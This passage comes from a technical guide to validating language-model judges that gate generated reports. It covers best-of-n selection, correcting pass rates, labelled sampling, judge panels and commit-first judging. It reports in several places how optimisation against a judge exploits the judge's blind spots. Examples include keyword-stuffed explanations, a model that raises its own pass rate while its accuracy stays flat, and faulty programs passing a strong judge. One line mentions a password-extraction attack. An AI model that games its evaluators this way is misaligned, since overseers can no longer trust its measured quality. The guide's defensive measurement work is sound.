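Unselected drafts have an average true quality of 0.31. Judge A overrates the two rarest outputs. Best-of-n selection with this judge raises the average to 0.68 at n = 8, because it mostly selects output c. The average falls to 0.29 by n = 100, and selection eventually settles on output e, which has a true quality of 0.10. A simplified version of training peaks at 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting. A simplified version of prompt revision ends at 0.60, because a limit on how far it can shift the outputs prevents it from concentrating entirely on output e.

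Judge B overrates the writer's most common output, which is worthless. Choosing the higher-scoring of just two drafts lowers average quality to 0.18. Limiting prompt revision no longer protects against this error, because the writer already produces the overrated output often. True quality falls to 0.04 while the judge's score reaches 0.87.

Wahi concludes that no method is always the safest. Limiting how far optimisation moves the outputs helps against faults that are rare at the start, but not against common ones. In best-of-n, n sets such a limit. Capping the number of words changed in a prompt does not limit how far the outputs move, because a one-line instruction can alter every output.

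Wahi's earlier paper, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), describes a real case of prompt revision. The judge favoured certain keywords in the explanations for each verdict. An automatic optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed passage full of those words. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

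Many systems combine prompt revision, selection and training. A revised prompt can make a fault more common, selection can then favour it, and training on the selected outputs can make it permanent. Testing each stage separately would miss this, so the operator should test the whole system.

### Setting n from held-out labels

To choose n, the firm needs true-quality labels for drafts across the judge's whole ranking. It could generate 32 drafts for each of 200 topics and rank them within each topic by the judge's score. Experts would then label the drafts without seeing the scores. Averaging the labels at each rank across topics gives an estimate of Q. Tied drafts should each receive the average label of their group.

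As with retry caps, one pool of drafts is enough to estimate every n up to its size. If the pool has K drafts per topic, and n of them are drawn at random, the chance that the best of these is the draft with rank j, counting from the bottom, is

C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose a small pilot has four drafts per topic, and the share of good drafts from lowest to highest rank is 40%, 60%, 80% and 60%. The expected share of good selections is 60% with one draft, 67% with two, 65% with three and 60% with four. The firm should generate two.

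Labelling all 6,400 drafts in the larger pool would be expensive. At n = 8, the selected draft is among the top eight of 32 in 93% of cases. The firm could therefore label 2,800 drafts, made up of the top eight for each topic and a random quarter of the rest, and give each label from the rest four times the weight.

The best n in one sample may be best only by luck, so Gui and colleagues split the prompts into two halves. In the first half, they check whether the top eighth of answers is worse than the average answer. If it is, they limit n to the value that did best in that half. Otherwise they keep n at 32. They measure the result on the second half, then swap the halves and repeat.

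Across all 65 combinations, this rule raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points compared with always using 32 drafts. Most of that gain came from the six failing combinations, where accuracy rose by 9.2 points. A softer rule, which sometimes picks a draft other than the top one, did about as well. The scores alone could not replace labels, because the spread of the top scores predicted failures worse than chance.

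The firm should also plan for sampling error. Even with 500 problems and 256 answers to each, the interval around the 6-point drop on MATH-500 was more than 5 points wide. A pilot with 200 topics could miss a loss of 2 or 3 points. If several values of n perform about equally well, the smallest takes the least compute and relies least on the judge's extreme scores.

The pilot can't support a value of n above the number of drafts it tested per topic. Each writer and kind of task also needs its own curve. Among Llama-3-8B's programs, the eighth that Eurus-7B scored highest were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average, but among Claude 3 Haiku's programs, the top-scoring eighth were correct 12.7 points less often than average. A limit set with one writer could therefore be badly wrong for the other.

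## Validating the judge on the outputs it will actually see

A judge's false acceptance rate depends on which bad outputs it sees, so Dorner and colleagues define a judge's acceptance rates separately for each model it evaluates. A validation set collected before optimisation measures the rates for a model that the firm may no longer be using.

### How a change in faults changes the error rate

Suppose 60% of the firm's first drafts are good. Of the bad ones, 90% have obvious faults, such as a missing section, and 10% have subtle ones, such as a figure that the cited source doesn't support. The judge accepts 95% of good reports. It catches 98% of reports with obvious faults but only 40% of those with subtle ones, so its false acceptance rate is

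0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 7.8%

The firm then trains the writer against the judge. Obvious faults lower the score, so most of them disappear, while subtle faults usually go unpunished and spread. Afterwards 60% of reports are still good, but now 20% of the bad ones have obvious faults and 80% have subtle ones. The false acceptance rate is

0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 48.4%

| Per 1,000 reports | Before training | After training |
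|---|---|---|
| Good | 600 | 600 |
| Bad, obvious fault | 360 | 80 |
| Bad, subtle fault | 40 | 320 |
| Good reports accepted | 570 | 570 |
| Bad reports accepted | 31 | 194 |
| Pass rate | 60% | 76% |
| Precision | 95% | 75% |

The pass rate has risen by 16 percentage points although the writer produces no more good reports than before.

But a higher false acceptance rate doesn't always mean the released reports are worse. Suppose training had instead led the writer to repair 350 of the 360 reports with obvious faults and leave the 40 subtle ones alone. The remaining bad reports would again be 20% obvious and 80% subtle, and the judge would again accept 48.4% of them. But only 50 in 1,000 reports would be bad, so precision would rise to 97%.

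### Correcting the pass rate

An operator who knows the judge's acceptance rates can use them to work back from the pass rate to the share of good outputs. As before, t is the true acceptance rate and f is the false acceptance rate. If P is the pass rate and θ is the share of outputs that are good, then

P = tθ + f(1 − θ)

and therefore

θ = (P − f) / (t − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language-model judges.

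If the firm applies its old acceptance rates to the new pass rate of 76.4%, it gets

(0.764 − 0.078) / (0.95 − 0.078) = 0.79

The firm would report that 79% of the trained writer's reports are good, when only 60% actually are. The corrected figure is less accurate than the uncorrected pass rate. The firm would also expect a precision of 98%, but only 75% of the reports it releases are good.

The formula works if the judge's chance of accepting an output depends only on whether the output is good. The share of good outputs can then rise or fall without invalidating the old rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) analyses which corrections remain valid under similar assumptions when the outputs change. The condition fails in the example because a bad report with a subtle fault is 30 times as likely to pass as one with an obvious fault.

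The size of the resulting error is

(θ × change in t + (1 − θ) × change in f) / (t − f)

where the t and f in the divisor are the old rates. In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.406 / 0.872, or 19 percentage points. As Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out, dividing by t − f (Youden's J) makes the correction fragile when the judge is weak. If the old J were 0.3, a rise of just 10 points in the false acceptance rate would put the estimate 13 points too high.

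The correction applies to all attempts, including rejected ones, so P can't be calculated from released reports alone. If the system retries every topic until a report passes, all the released reports have passed, so P would be 100% and the formula would give an impossible 106% as the share of good reports. To estimate that share for released reports, the firm has to label a sample of them.

Medical researchers call the same problem spectrum bias. A test evaluated on patients with advanced disease and on healthy volunteers may detect nearly every case. In a clinic where many patients have early disease, the same test may miss a large share of them. Optimising against a judge can also make flawed outputs harder for that judge to detect, whereas patients don't usually become harder to diagnose because a test exists.

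### How well acceptance rates carry over

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* provides the closest real match to the worked example. The study trained small writers on school mathematics problems against fixed judges, whose thresholds were set before training so that each accepted 80% of correct answers. For a writer with 0.5 billion parameters, the false acceptance rate then rose from 16% to 47% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, from 27% to 86% with a 3-billion-parameter judge and from 45% to 99% with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge.

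The rate rose in all 12 combinations of writer and judge. Average accuracy on new problems never improved by more than 4 percentage points, and it fell with the weaker judges. One wrong answer that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted was correct until its last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. These results come from small models and one set of problems, so they are a poor guide to how large the shift would be elsewhere. They do show that a threshold set carefully before training can let through most wrong answers afterwards.

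*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges used in safety testing can also become much less reliable on outputs from adversarial attacks.

Judges can lose accuracy without any optimisation against them. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained nine judges on answers to competition-style mathematics problems from four relatively weak models. In each test, a judge had to pick the better of two answers from the same model, one correct and one incorrect. All nine judges were less accurate on answers from five stronger, mostly newer models, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training judges on the stronger models' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

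The opposite change reduced accuracy less. On weak answers, judges trained on strong answers scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on weak answers. The losses in both directions are modest, but none of the models that produced the answers had been optimised against these judges. A judge's accuracy at choosing between two answers also can't be converted directly into the rate at which it accepts answers.

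Fiedler measured acceptance rates for two judges on multiple-choice questions in mathematics and biology, using answers from two models. The table gives J for each case. A J of 0 means the judge accepts good and bad answers equally often.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
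| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

For both judges, chance could explain the difference between the two models in mathematics but not in biology. An operator who checked only mathematics would have had little reason to suspect the problem in biology. In one comparison, applying the same acceptance rates to both models produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better.

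A calibration sometimes carries over to new outputs. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg (2025) used answers from Llama 3.3 70B to learn how scores from a cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, related to scores from GPT-5, which stood in for true quality. The prompts were about 5,000 requests from real users. The calibration estimated average quality correctly, within sampling error, for the same model with a new random seed, the same model with a modified prompt, and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. But for a version that gave deliberately unhelpful answers, it overestimated average quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

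In the test behind these results, the operator labels a small sample of each new writer's outputs, subtracts the calibrated prediction from each label, and checks whether the differences average zero. Landesberg recommends 50 to 200 labels per writer, which is enough to detect an error of 0.31 but not a small one. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, then 100 labels give a standard error of 0.04 for the average difference.

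An average error of zero can also hide errors that cancel out. For example, a calibration might underrate the reports that a gate rejects and overrate the ones it releases. Landesberg suggests repeating the check within each tenth of the distribution, and the parts above the threshold matter most for a gate. None of the three writers that passed the test had been optimised against the judge, so their results are weak evidence about a writer that has.

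Validation before optimisation is still useful for ruling out poor judges. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) first tested how well judges separated better from worse outputs in stored data, then let each judge decide which changes to a system to keep. Where the judge failed the first test, its false acceptance rate was 33% on factual questions and 50% on mathematics. Where it passed, it never accepted a change that made the system worse. Passing such a test justifies continuing with a judge, but the firm still needs to measure the judge's errors on optimised outputs.

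### What a small labelled set can guarantee

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a system's failure rate is below a limit the operator chooses, such as 10% bad outputs. The operator uses a small set of expert-labelled outputs to estimate how often the judge accepts good and bad outputs, and the judge alone scores a much larger set. The method converts the limit on bad outputs into a limit on the share of outputs the judge can reject, then lowers that second limit to allow for sampling error in both sets. If the method's assumptions hold, a system that exceeds the failure limit has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

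Suppose the firm estimates the judge's first-draft rates from 300 good reports and 100 bad ones, and the judge scores another 10,000 reports. If exactly 10% of those 10,000 were bad, the judge would reject 13.7% of the 10,000. After the allowance for sampling error, the system passes the test only if the judge rejects less than 11.7%.

The guarantee holds only if both sets are independent samples of the same kind of output. Suppose the 10,000 reports instead come from the trained writer, and 12% of them are bad. The judge now misses so many faults that it rejects only 10.6% of reports. The system then passes the test about 83% of the time, even though it should almost never pass.

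The method also relies on normal approximations, which Feng and colleagues warn may be inaccurate when the labelled set is extremely small or failures are rare. In some cases, a judge may add nothing to the expert labels. By the paper's criterion, if 5% of reports were actually bad, the judge's error rates on first drafts would be too high for this test to outperform the expert labels alone. At those rates, the judge would wrongly reject almost as many good reports as there were bad ones in total.

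### Drawing the sample

The most dependable way to validate the judge is to label a sample of the reports that the gate releases under the system's current writer, judge, threshold and search settings.

Suppose the firm released 4,000 reports last month and can afford 400 expert labels. A simple random sample would include only about 60 late attempts that scored just above the threshold. These appear to be most at risk, based on the score-band plot and the figures for precision by attempt. The firm can instead divide the releases into groups and label more reports from the risky ones.

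| Group | Released | Labelled | Bad among those labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 8 to 8.5, attempts 1 and 2 | 1,600 | 100 | 12 (12%) |
| Score 8 to 8.5, later attempts | 600 | 120 | 42 (35%) |
| Score above 8.5, attempts 1 and 2 | 1,500 | 80 | 4 (5%) |
| Score above 8.5, later attempts | 300 | 100 | 20 (20%) |

Of the 400 labelled reports, 78 are bad, or 19.5%, but the sample contains too many risky reports. As with the score bands, the firm has to weight each group's share of bad reports by the number released:

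1,600 × 0.12 + 600 × 0.35 + 1,500 × 0.05 + 300 × 0.20 = 537

About 13.4% of the 4,000 releases are bad, so precision is 86.6%. The standard error is 1.7 percentage points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 400. The extra labels improve the estimates for the risky groups. For late attempts near the threshold, for example, the standard error is 4.4 points, compared with about 6 in a simple random sample.

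The firm should label a reasonable number of high-scoring reports, in case the judge consistently misses some kind of fault. If the system keeps the highest-scoring of n drafts, the firm should oversample the top-scoring drafts. Labelled drafts on the same topic may share faults, so the firm should treat each topic as one unit when it calculates the standard error.

The choice of sample can matter a lot when validating a judge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used an automated pipeline with a language-model judge to decide whether citations were real. On the first check set, the pipeline was right 96% of the time. But 88% of those citations were real and only six were fabricated, so a program that called every citation real would have scored 88%. The difference between the two scores could have been due to chance.

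The study then drew 150 citations from four groups in the collection it was analysing, including more fabricated ones. One person labelled them without seeing the pipeline's evidence. After weighting, the pipeline's accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 54.6% for calling every citation real. This accuracy was much lower than on the first sample, but it was far stronger evidence that the pipeline could tell real citations from fabricated ones. Most of the errors were false alarms, which there was no reason to expect from the first sample.

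Experts should see the firm's reports in random order, without the score, the verdict or the attempt number. An expert who knows a report scored 9.5 may look less carefully for faults. A second expert should label part of the sample independently to show how often experts disagree. Labelling mistakes matter most when bad reports are rare. If 2% of reports are bad and experts wrongly fail 2% of the good ones, about half of the reports they fail are good.

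The sample should include some rejected drafts as well. Labels on released reports give the gate's precision, but they can't show how many good drafts the judge throws away. Suppose the system also produced 6,000 rejected drafts last month, and experts find that 15% of a random sample of 150 are good. Scaling up gives these totals:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3,463 | 900 | 4,363 |
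| Bad | 537 | 5,100 | 5,637 |

The true acceptance rate is 3,463 of 4,363, or 79%, and the false acceptance rate is 537 of 5,637, or 9.5%. These rates describe the judge on the system's current attempts, so the firm can use them in the Rogan–Gladen formula until something changes. Mixing the rejected drafts in with the released ones also keeps experts from assuming that everything they read has passed.

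### How many labels to collect

For a simple random sample, the number of labels needed to estimate an error rate p to within m either way, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

If about 10% of released reports are bad, estimating that rate to within 3 percentage points takes 384 labels, and halving the margin takes four times as many.

| Share of releases that are bad | Within 5 points | Within 3 points | Within 2 points |
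|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 203 | 456 |
| 10% | 138 | 384 | 864 |
| 25% | 288 | 800 | 1,801 |

These numbers apply to one overall estimate. A firm that wants a separate estimate for each group of reports needs a sample of this kind from each group.

Measuring the false acceptance rate takes more labels, because only bad outputs count towards it. With a rate near 48%, estimating it to within 10 points requires 96 bad outputs. If 40% of attempts are bad, the firm has to label about 240 attempts to find that many.

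Errors can exist even when a sample contains none. If 1% of reports were bad, a random sample of 300 would have a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of containing no bad ones. Finding no errors in 300 reports therefore gives a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the error rate. In general, when no errors are found, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of labels. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) reports a set of tests that raised no false alarms on 326 clean cases. The 95% interval for the false alarm rate is 0% to 1.2%, slightly wider than the rule suggests because it is two-sided.

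The firm might need fewer labels if it combines them with many verdicts from the judge. But Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method of combining them can reduce the number of labels by more than half if the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates. Among released reports, accept-or-reject verdicts don't reduce the number at all because they are all the same, so only differences in the judge's scores can help.

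Any corrected figure should also reflect the uncertainty in the labels it is based on. In Landesberg's experiments, 95% intervals that treated the calibration as exact contained the true value only 15–52% of the time. Recalculating the calibration on many random resamples of the data and correcting for bias raised that share to 93–99%.

### When to validate again

The judge needs a new validation whenever a change affects which outputs reach it or which ones pass. These changes include a new writer, a revised writing prompt, another round of training, a higher retry cap, a larger n, a different threshold, and a new mix of topics. They also include any update to the judge, even one the model's provider makes without the firm's involvement.

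When the judge changes, comparing the old and new judges' verdicts on the old labelled reports shows what the update changed. But those reports don't measure how well the judge performs on a new writer's outputs.

Between full validations, the firm can label a small random sample of releases each month. Suppose about 10% of releases are normally bad, and the firm treats 16 or more bad releases in a sample of 100 as a warning. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false warning in a given month is 4%. If the share of bad releases has doubled to 20%, the chance of a warning is 87%. Over a year without any change, the chance of at least one false warning is 39%, so after a warning the firm should label a larger sample before concluding that the gate has failed.

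The logs provide signals that take less effort to obtain. A jump in the pass rate, like the one in the worked example, is a reason to label a new sample early. Landesberg also recommends a warning if more than 5% of scores fall outside the range of the labelled data, since there is no evidence to support the calibration there. Stable scores are weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because a writer can replace one kind of fault with another that scores the same.

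### Reusing a validation set

Using the same labels to improve a judge and to measure its accuracy saves money, but it tends to make the judge look more accurate than it is. This is the optimizer's curse, which applies to selecting prompts as it does to selecting reports. Suppose the firm tries 20 versions of the judge's prompt on the same 200 labelled reports. Each version is right 85% of the time, but its measured accuracy has a sampling error with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. If those errors were independent, the best of the 20 would appear to be right almost 90% of the time. In practice the errors are correlated, because every version judges the same reports. With a correlation of 0.5, the best version would still look about 3 points better than it is.

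Editing the prompt to fix particular errors can make the measured accuracy even less reliable. At 85% accuracy, the judge gets 30 of the 200 reports wrong. A developer could add a rule for each of those 30 until the judge reached 100% accuracy on the set, even if the rules didn't improve its accuracy on new reports.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues formalised this problem in 2015 as adaptive data analysis. If an analyst fixes a list of questions before looking at the data, a modest increase in sample size keeps all the answers reliable. The usual guarantees no longer hold if each new question depends on earlier answers, because the analyst's choices then depend partly on chance features of that sample. They proposed a "reusable holdout", which gives the analyst only limited, slightly noisy information about the reserved data and so allows many more questions, though not an unlimited number.

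Most operators will find it easier to keep three separate labelled sets: one to write and adjust the judge's prompt, another to choose among the finished versions, and a third to measure the chosen version once. Feng and colleagues also call for a separate set for choosing a judge. If reuse is unavoidable, they recommend a standard correction, such as Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, a 5% chance becomes 0.25% for each, and keeping the same margin takes about 2.9 times as many labels. The correction works if the operator fixed the list of candidates in advance, but not if it kept editing a prompt in response to the results.

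The validation sets should also cover different topics. Singh and colleagues tested judges on new answers to questions from their training data and to questions outside it. Accuracy was 2.1 to 10.2 percentage points lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons. Validating those judges only on familiar topics would have overstated their accuracy on new ones.

Labelled reports also stop being an independent check on the optimisation if the firm uses them to develop the writer, whether as examples in its prompt, as training data, or to choose the retry cap. After acting on the results of a final validation, the firm can move the reports it used into its development set and draw a new sample for the next validation.

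## Choosing changes to the gate and the search

Once the firm knows how often its gate fails and on which reports, it can choose changes that suit the kind of error. Some remedies reduce only judge noise, and a few of those make a blind spot more harmful. The caps on retries and on n limit how far the search can exploit either kind of error, but they don't change the judge.

### Raising the threshold

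In the normal model, raising the threshold from 8 to 9 increases the mean true quality of accepted reports from 1.32 to 1.75 points above average. However, it cuts the pass rate from 7.9% to 1.7%, and accepted reports still cluster at the new threshold. If the firm requires a true quality of 8, precision rises from 18% to 37%.

Raising the threshold can lower the average quality of accepted reports if the judge has a blind spot. If the 1% of drafts with invented sources all score 9 or more, the stricter gate rejects most of the sound reports but none of the drafts with invented sources, whose share of accepted reports rises from 11% to 37%. Because the true quality of those drafts is 3, the average for accepted reports falls from 6.8 to 6.0, and each release takes three times as many drafts. The firm should therefore check the top of its score-band plot before raising the threshold.

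### Averaging verdicts

If all of the judge's error is noise, averaging four calls cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.25. The expected true quality of a report with an average score of s rises from s/2 to

s / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8s

If half of the error variance persists from one call to the next, averaging four calls leaves an error variance of 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625, and the expected quality is only about 0.62s. Even unlimited calls could not raise it above 0.67s.

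Raising the threshold is also an alternative to averaging. In the half-persistent case, averaging four judge calls per draft at a threshold of 8 gives a mean true quality of 7.57 and takes about 17 drafts and 69 judge calls per release. A single call per draft reaches the same quality at a threshold of about 8.6, with 29 drafts and 29 calls. Averaging is cheaper only if a draft costs more than about three judge calls.

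Recent judges often have little noise to average away. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare pairs of chatbot answers on which a user had already voted. For about 500 pairs, they ran each comparison three times, and the judges gave the same verdict all three times in 81% to 100% of cases. Yet the judges agreed little with the users (median kappa 0.22). Some of that disagreement must come from the users, since each pair had only one vote.

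*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that scores from three different judges varied two to four times as much as scores from ten reruns of one judge. The variance formula in *CyclicJudge* (2026) covers both sources of variation. More calls shrink the noise terms, but only adding different judges shrinks the term for judge bias. The formula measures each judge's bias against the pool's average, so it leaves out any fault that the whole pool misses.

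Where noise does matter, the firm can limit rescoring to close scores. Landesberg simulated a scheme that scored each of four answers once, then rescored the top two only if their scores were close. It kept 87% of the small accuracy gain from scoring every answer five times, with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20. A gate that rescores close cases should include drafts just above and just below the threshold, and use each draft's average score. Rescoring only the near misses until one passes would again let drafts through because of noise.

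### Repeated checking with regeneration

Averaging can also take the form of a vote. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) run the same checking model n times on each output. If at least k of the checks approve, the system releases the output. Otherwise it generates a new one and repeats the checks.

In one test, a scripted rebuttal pressed GPT-4o-mini to give up its answer to a mathematics problem, and 62% of its answers were then wrong. With six checks per output, 15.6% of accepted answers were wrong, and each accepted answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one. In another test, an attack prompt got a customer service bot to reveal a password in 22% of its replies. With six checks per output, 3.2% of accepted replies were unsafe.

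The paper describes the rule as four approvals out of six, but its simpler formula gives the predicted failure rates, 15.5% and 2.2%, only for three out of six. For four, the formula gives 3.7% and 0.4%. An operator who wants to copy the settings should recalculate them.

That formula also tends to overstate safety, because it applies one average approval rate to all bad outputs. Some bad outputs pass most of the checkers, and those are the ones that get through. A second estimator uses each sampled output's own approval rate. On the mathematics task, the simple formula implies that each tenfold cut in failures adds about 4 times the cost of an unchecked answer, while the second estimator implies about 10 times.

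Watts and Sokol prove that failures can fall exponentially with cost if at least one good output has a higher approval rate than every bad one. That condition fails if the judge has a blind spot, meaning a fault that every check approves. Suppose 1% of answers in the mathematics task had such a fault. Requiring three approvals out of six would leave 17% of accepted answers wrong, at 6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. Requiring all six would leave 15% wrong, at 41 times the cost. Requiring twelve out of twelve would leave 54% wrong, because hardly any good answers would get all twelve approvals.

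### Comparing drafts in pairs

A judge that gives coarse scores may be able to detect differences between answers that its scores don't show. When Landesberg's judge scored answers separately, it tied 59.8% of the matched pairs. When it compared the two answers directly, it tied only 3.9%, and the share of possible improvement it captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. On the 3,662 pairs that were tied under separate scoring but not in the reference labels, direct comparison picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases.

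This gain did not carry over to a stricter test with four answers per prompt, in which the judge compared every pair. Recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5, while the number of tokens more than doubled. These runs covered only 100 and 40 prompts. In a larger analysis with an incomplete set of comparisons, recovery instead rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. The firm has to test the format with the number of drafts it will use.

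Comparing two answers also introduces an error, because some judges favour the answer in one position. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict went to the answer shown first in 21 of 29 tasks. Han and Kim ran every comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of calls, and counted a win only when the same answer won twice. Their judges gave consistent results in 79% to 89% of cases.

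Choosing the better of two drafts doesn't show that either is good enough, so the gate still needs a standard. The firm could compare each draft with a report that experts rated as just acceptable. This comparison will still miss invented sources if the judge doesn't check sources.

### Panels of judges

Different judges can in principle correct each other's blind spots, though shared errors limit the gain. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, their effective number is

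k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on three sets of questions about what follows from short passages, each labelled by 100 people. On the first set, the correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge on that set, but 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate on the other two. When all nine judges agreed on an answer in the first set, they were right 91% of the time.

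More capable judges may share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, giving them an effective number of 1.4. The correlation between frontier judges and small open-weight judges was only 0.07, so a mixed panel of eleven had an effective number of 3.8. Yet the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. The effective number measures how precisely a panel estimates an average, and a panel of weaker judges can score well on it while voting less accurately.

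Requiring a second judge to agree can filter out a poor judge's mistakes, but it leaves more comparisons undecided. Han and Kim looked at 23 comparisons between chatbots in which users had a clear preference. One judge reached a clear conclusion on 14 and was right on 7. When they also required a better judge to reach the same conclusion, 7 of the remaining 8 were right, but 15 comparisons had no conclusion. Requiring two good judges to agree did not help, because both had made the same single mistake.

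Optimisation makes panels of judges even weaker. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model answered school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, judged its own answers, and trained on those verdicts. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed near 20%. The wrong answers it learned to write also fooled judges not used in the training. A panel that passed an answer only if judges from three model families all accepted it passed 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. When Zhou trained the model directly against such a panel, the figure reached 73%.

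### Penalising unusual outputs

Judges tend to be least reliable on outputs unlike those they were built for, and a search for the highest score tends to find such outputs. Pessimistic selection subtracts a penalty for unusualness from each score before choosing an output. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of them. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unusual, so the penalty is larger.

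The researchers tested the penalty on school mathematics problems with 512 answers each. Selecting by reward alone gave an accuracy of 71.5%, and adding the penalty raised it to 81.1%. Using fewer answers would have achieved much of that gain without the penalty, since selection by reward alone had peaked at 79.3% with a smaller number. On a set of varied reasoning tasks that the penalty had not been trained for, accuracy with 512 answers was 1.7% by reward alone, 11.0% with reward and penalty combined, and 22.1% with the penalty alone. An operator who gets the best result by ignoring the reward model, as happened here, needs a different reward model.

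The tests used one small writer and mostly one reward model. The method also needs access to the judge's internal representations, which rules out most commercial models. Like a limit on n, the method does not protect against faults the writer commonly produces.

### Committing to an answer first

A judge that reads an answer before working out its own tends to accept whatever looks plausible. Zhou tested two instructions for the judge on the wrong answers that the trained model produced. The judge accepted 71.9% of them when it had to recompute the solution with the answer in view, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing.

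In another version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, then accepted that answer if it matched its own. On 1,319 problems, it accepted 97% of right answers and about 1% of wrong ones. If 20% of the model's answers were right, 95% of the accepted answers would be right, compared with about 21% under ordinary judging. Zhou then used this version as the training reward. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the model had not learned to exploit it, but the model's accuracy did not improve.

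A wrong answer now passes only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. The false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed the judge's own error rate on those problems. This limit offers little protection when the judge is weak. Zhou had judges pick programs from sets of 16 and measured how far the judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate. Committing first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion.

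Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same dependence with a much stronger judge. Each run produced 96 programs over twelve rounds, keeping the best two each time. Half of a program's score came from tests visible to the search and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. In two runs of a task to merge overlapping intervals, 90 and 93 programs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed a hidden test suite. The judge cited the faulty line of code as a reason for full marks. With commit-first judging, no program in either run scored that high and failed the hidden tests.

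On a second task, parsing durations written as text, commit-first judging raised the number of such programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution was wrong, so the search rewarded programs that shared its mistake.

An operator can check for this in advance by asking the judge to solve some tasks and marking its solutions against hidden tests, which cost Gozel a few pence per judge. The judge solved the duration task in none of three attempts and the interval task in one of three. The interval result would not have predicted two clean runs, so a useful check needs more attempts. Price was a poor guide to competence. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task every time, and under ordinary judging it let through only 4 faulty programs out of 96.

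The study covers four small tasks, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. The study's survey of existing software is easier to verify. Of 24 default judge configurations in eight popular evaluation frameworks, none made the judge commit first, and nine used the recompute instruction that failed in Zhou's test.

The method requires answers that a program can match, but a research report has no single answer. The firm could still apply it to parts of a report, for instance by having the judge look up a figure in the cited source before it sees the one in the draft.

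### Reviewing borderline reports

People can catch both noise and blind spots, but only in the reports they read. Of the 10,000 first drafts in the score-band plot, the gate accepts about 790. For a firm that is satisfied with a true quality of 7, 270 of those are bad. An editor who reads every report scoring between 8 and 8.5 reads half of the accepted reports and finds 176 of the bad ones. An editor who read the same number at random would find about 138.

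Adding the 100 drafts with invented sources, which all score 9 or more, raises the number of bad reports to 370. The editor still finds 176, none of them with invented sources. Reading at random would find about 167, including about 45 with invented sources, so the judge's failure to detect this one fault removes almost all of the advantage of borderline review.

The advantage can be small even without one, if the judge is poor at identifying borderline cases. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues, 2026) considers a conference that can give 30% of its submissions an extra review. A language model ranked 1,000 papers, and the researchers marked a borderline band around the acceptance point. In that band, 41% of papers were borderline according to the reviewers' scores and decisions, compared with 30% of papers chosen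 at random. A single review changed the predicted decision 2.4 percentage points more often for borderline papers.

For 30,000 submissions, sending the 9,000 extra reviews to the borderline band would improve an estimated 24 more decisions than assigning them at random. The same formula would give about 150 if the ranking had identified every borderline paper. Both figures assume that a changed decision is a better one.

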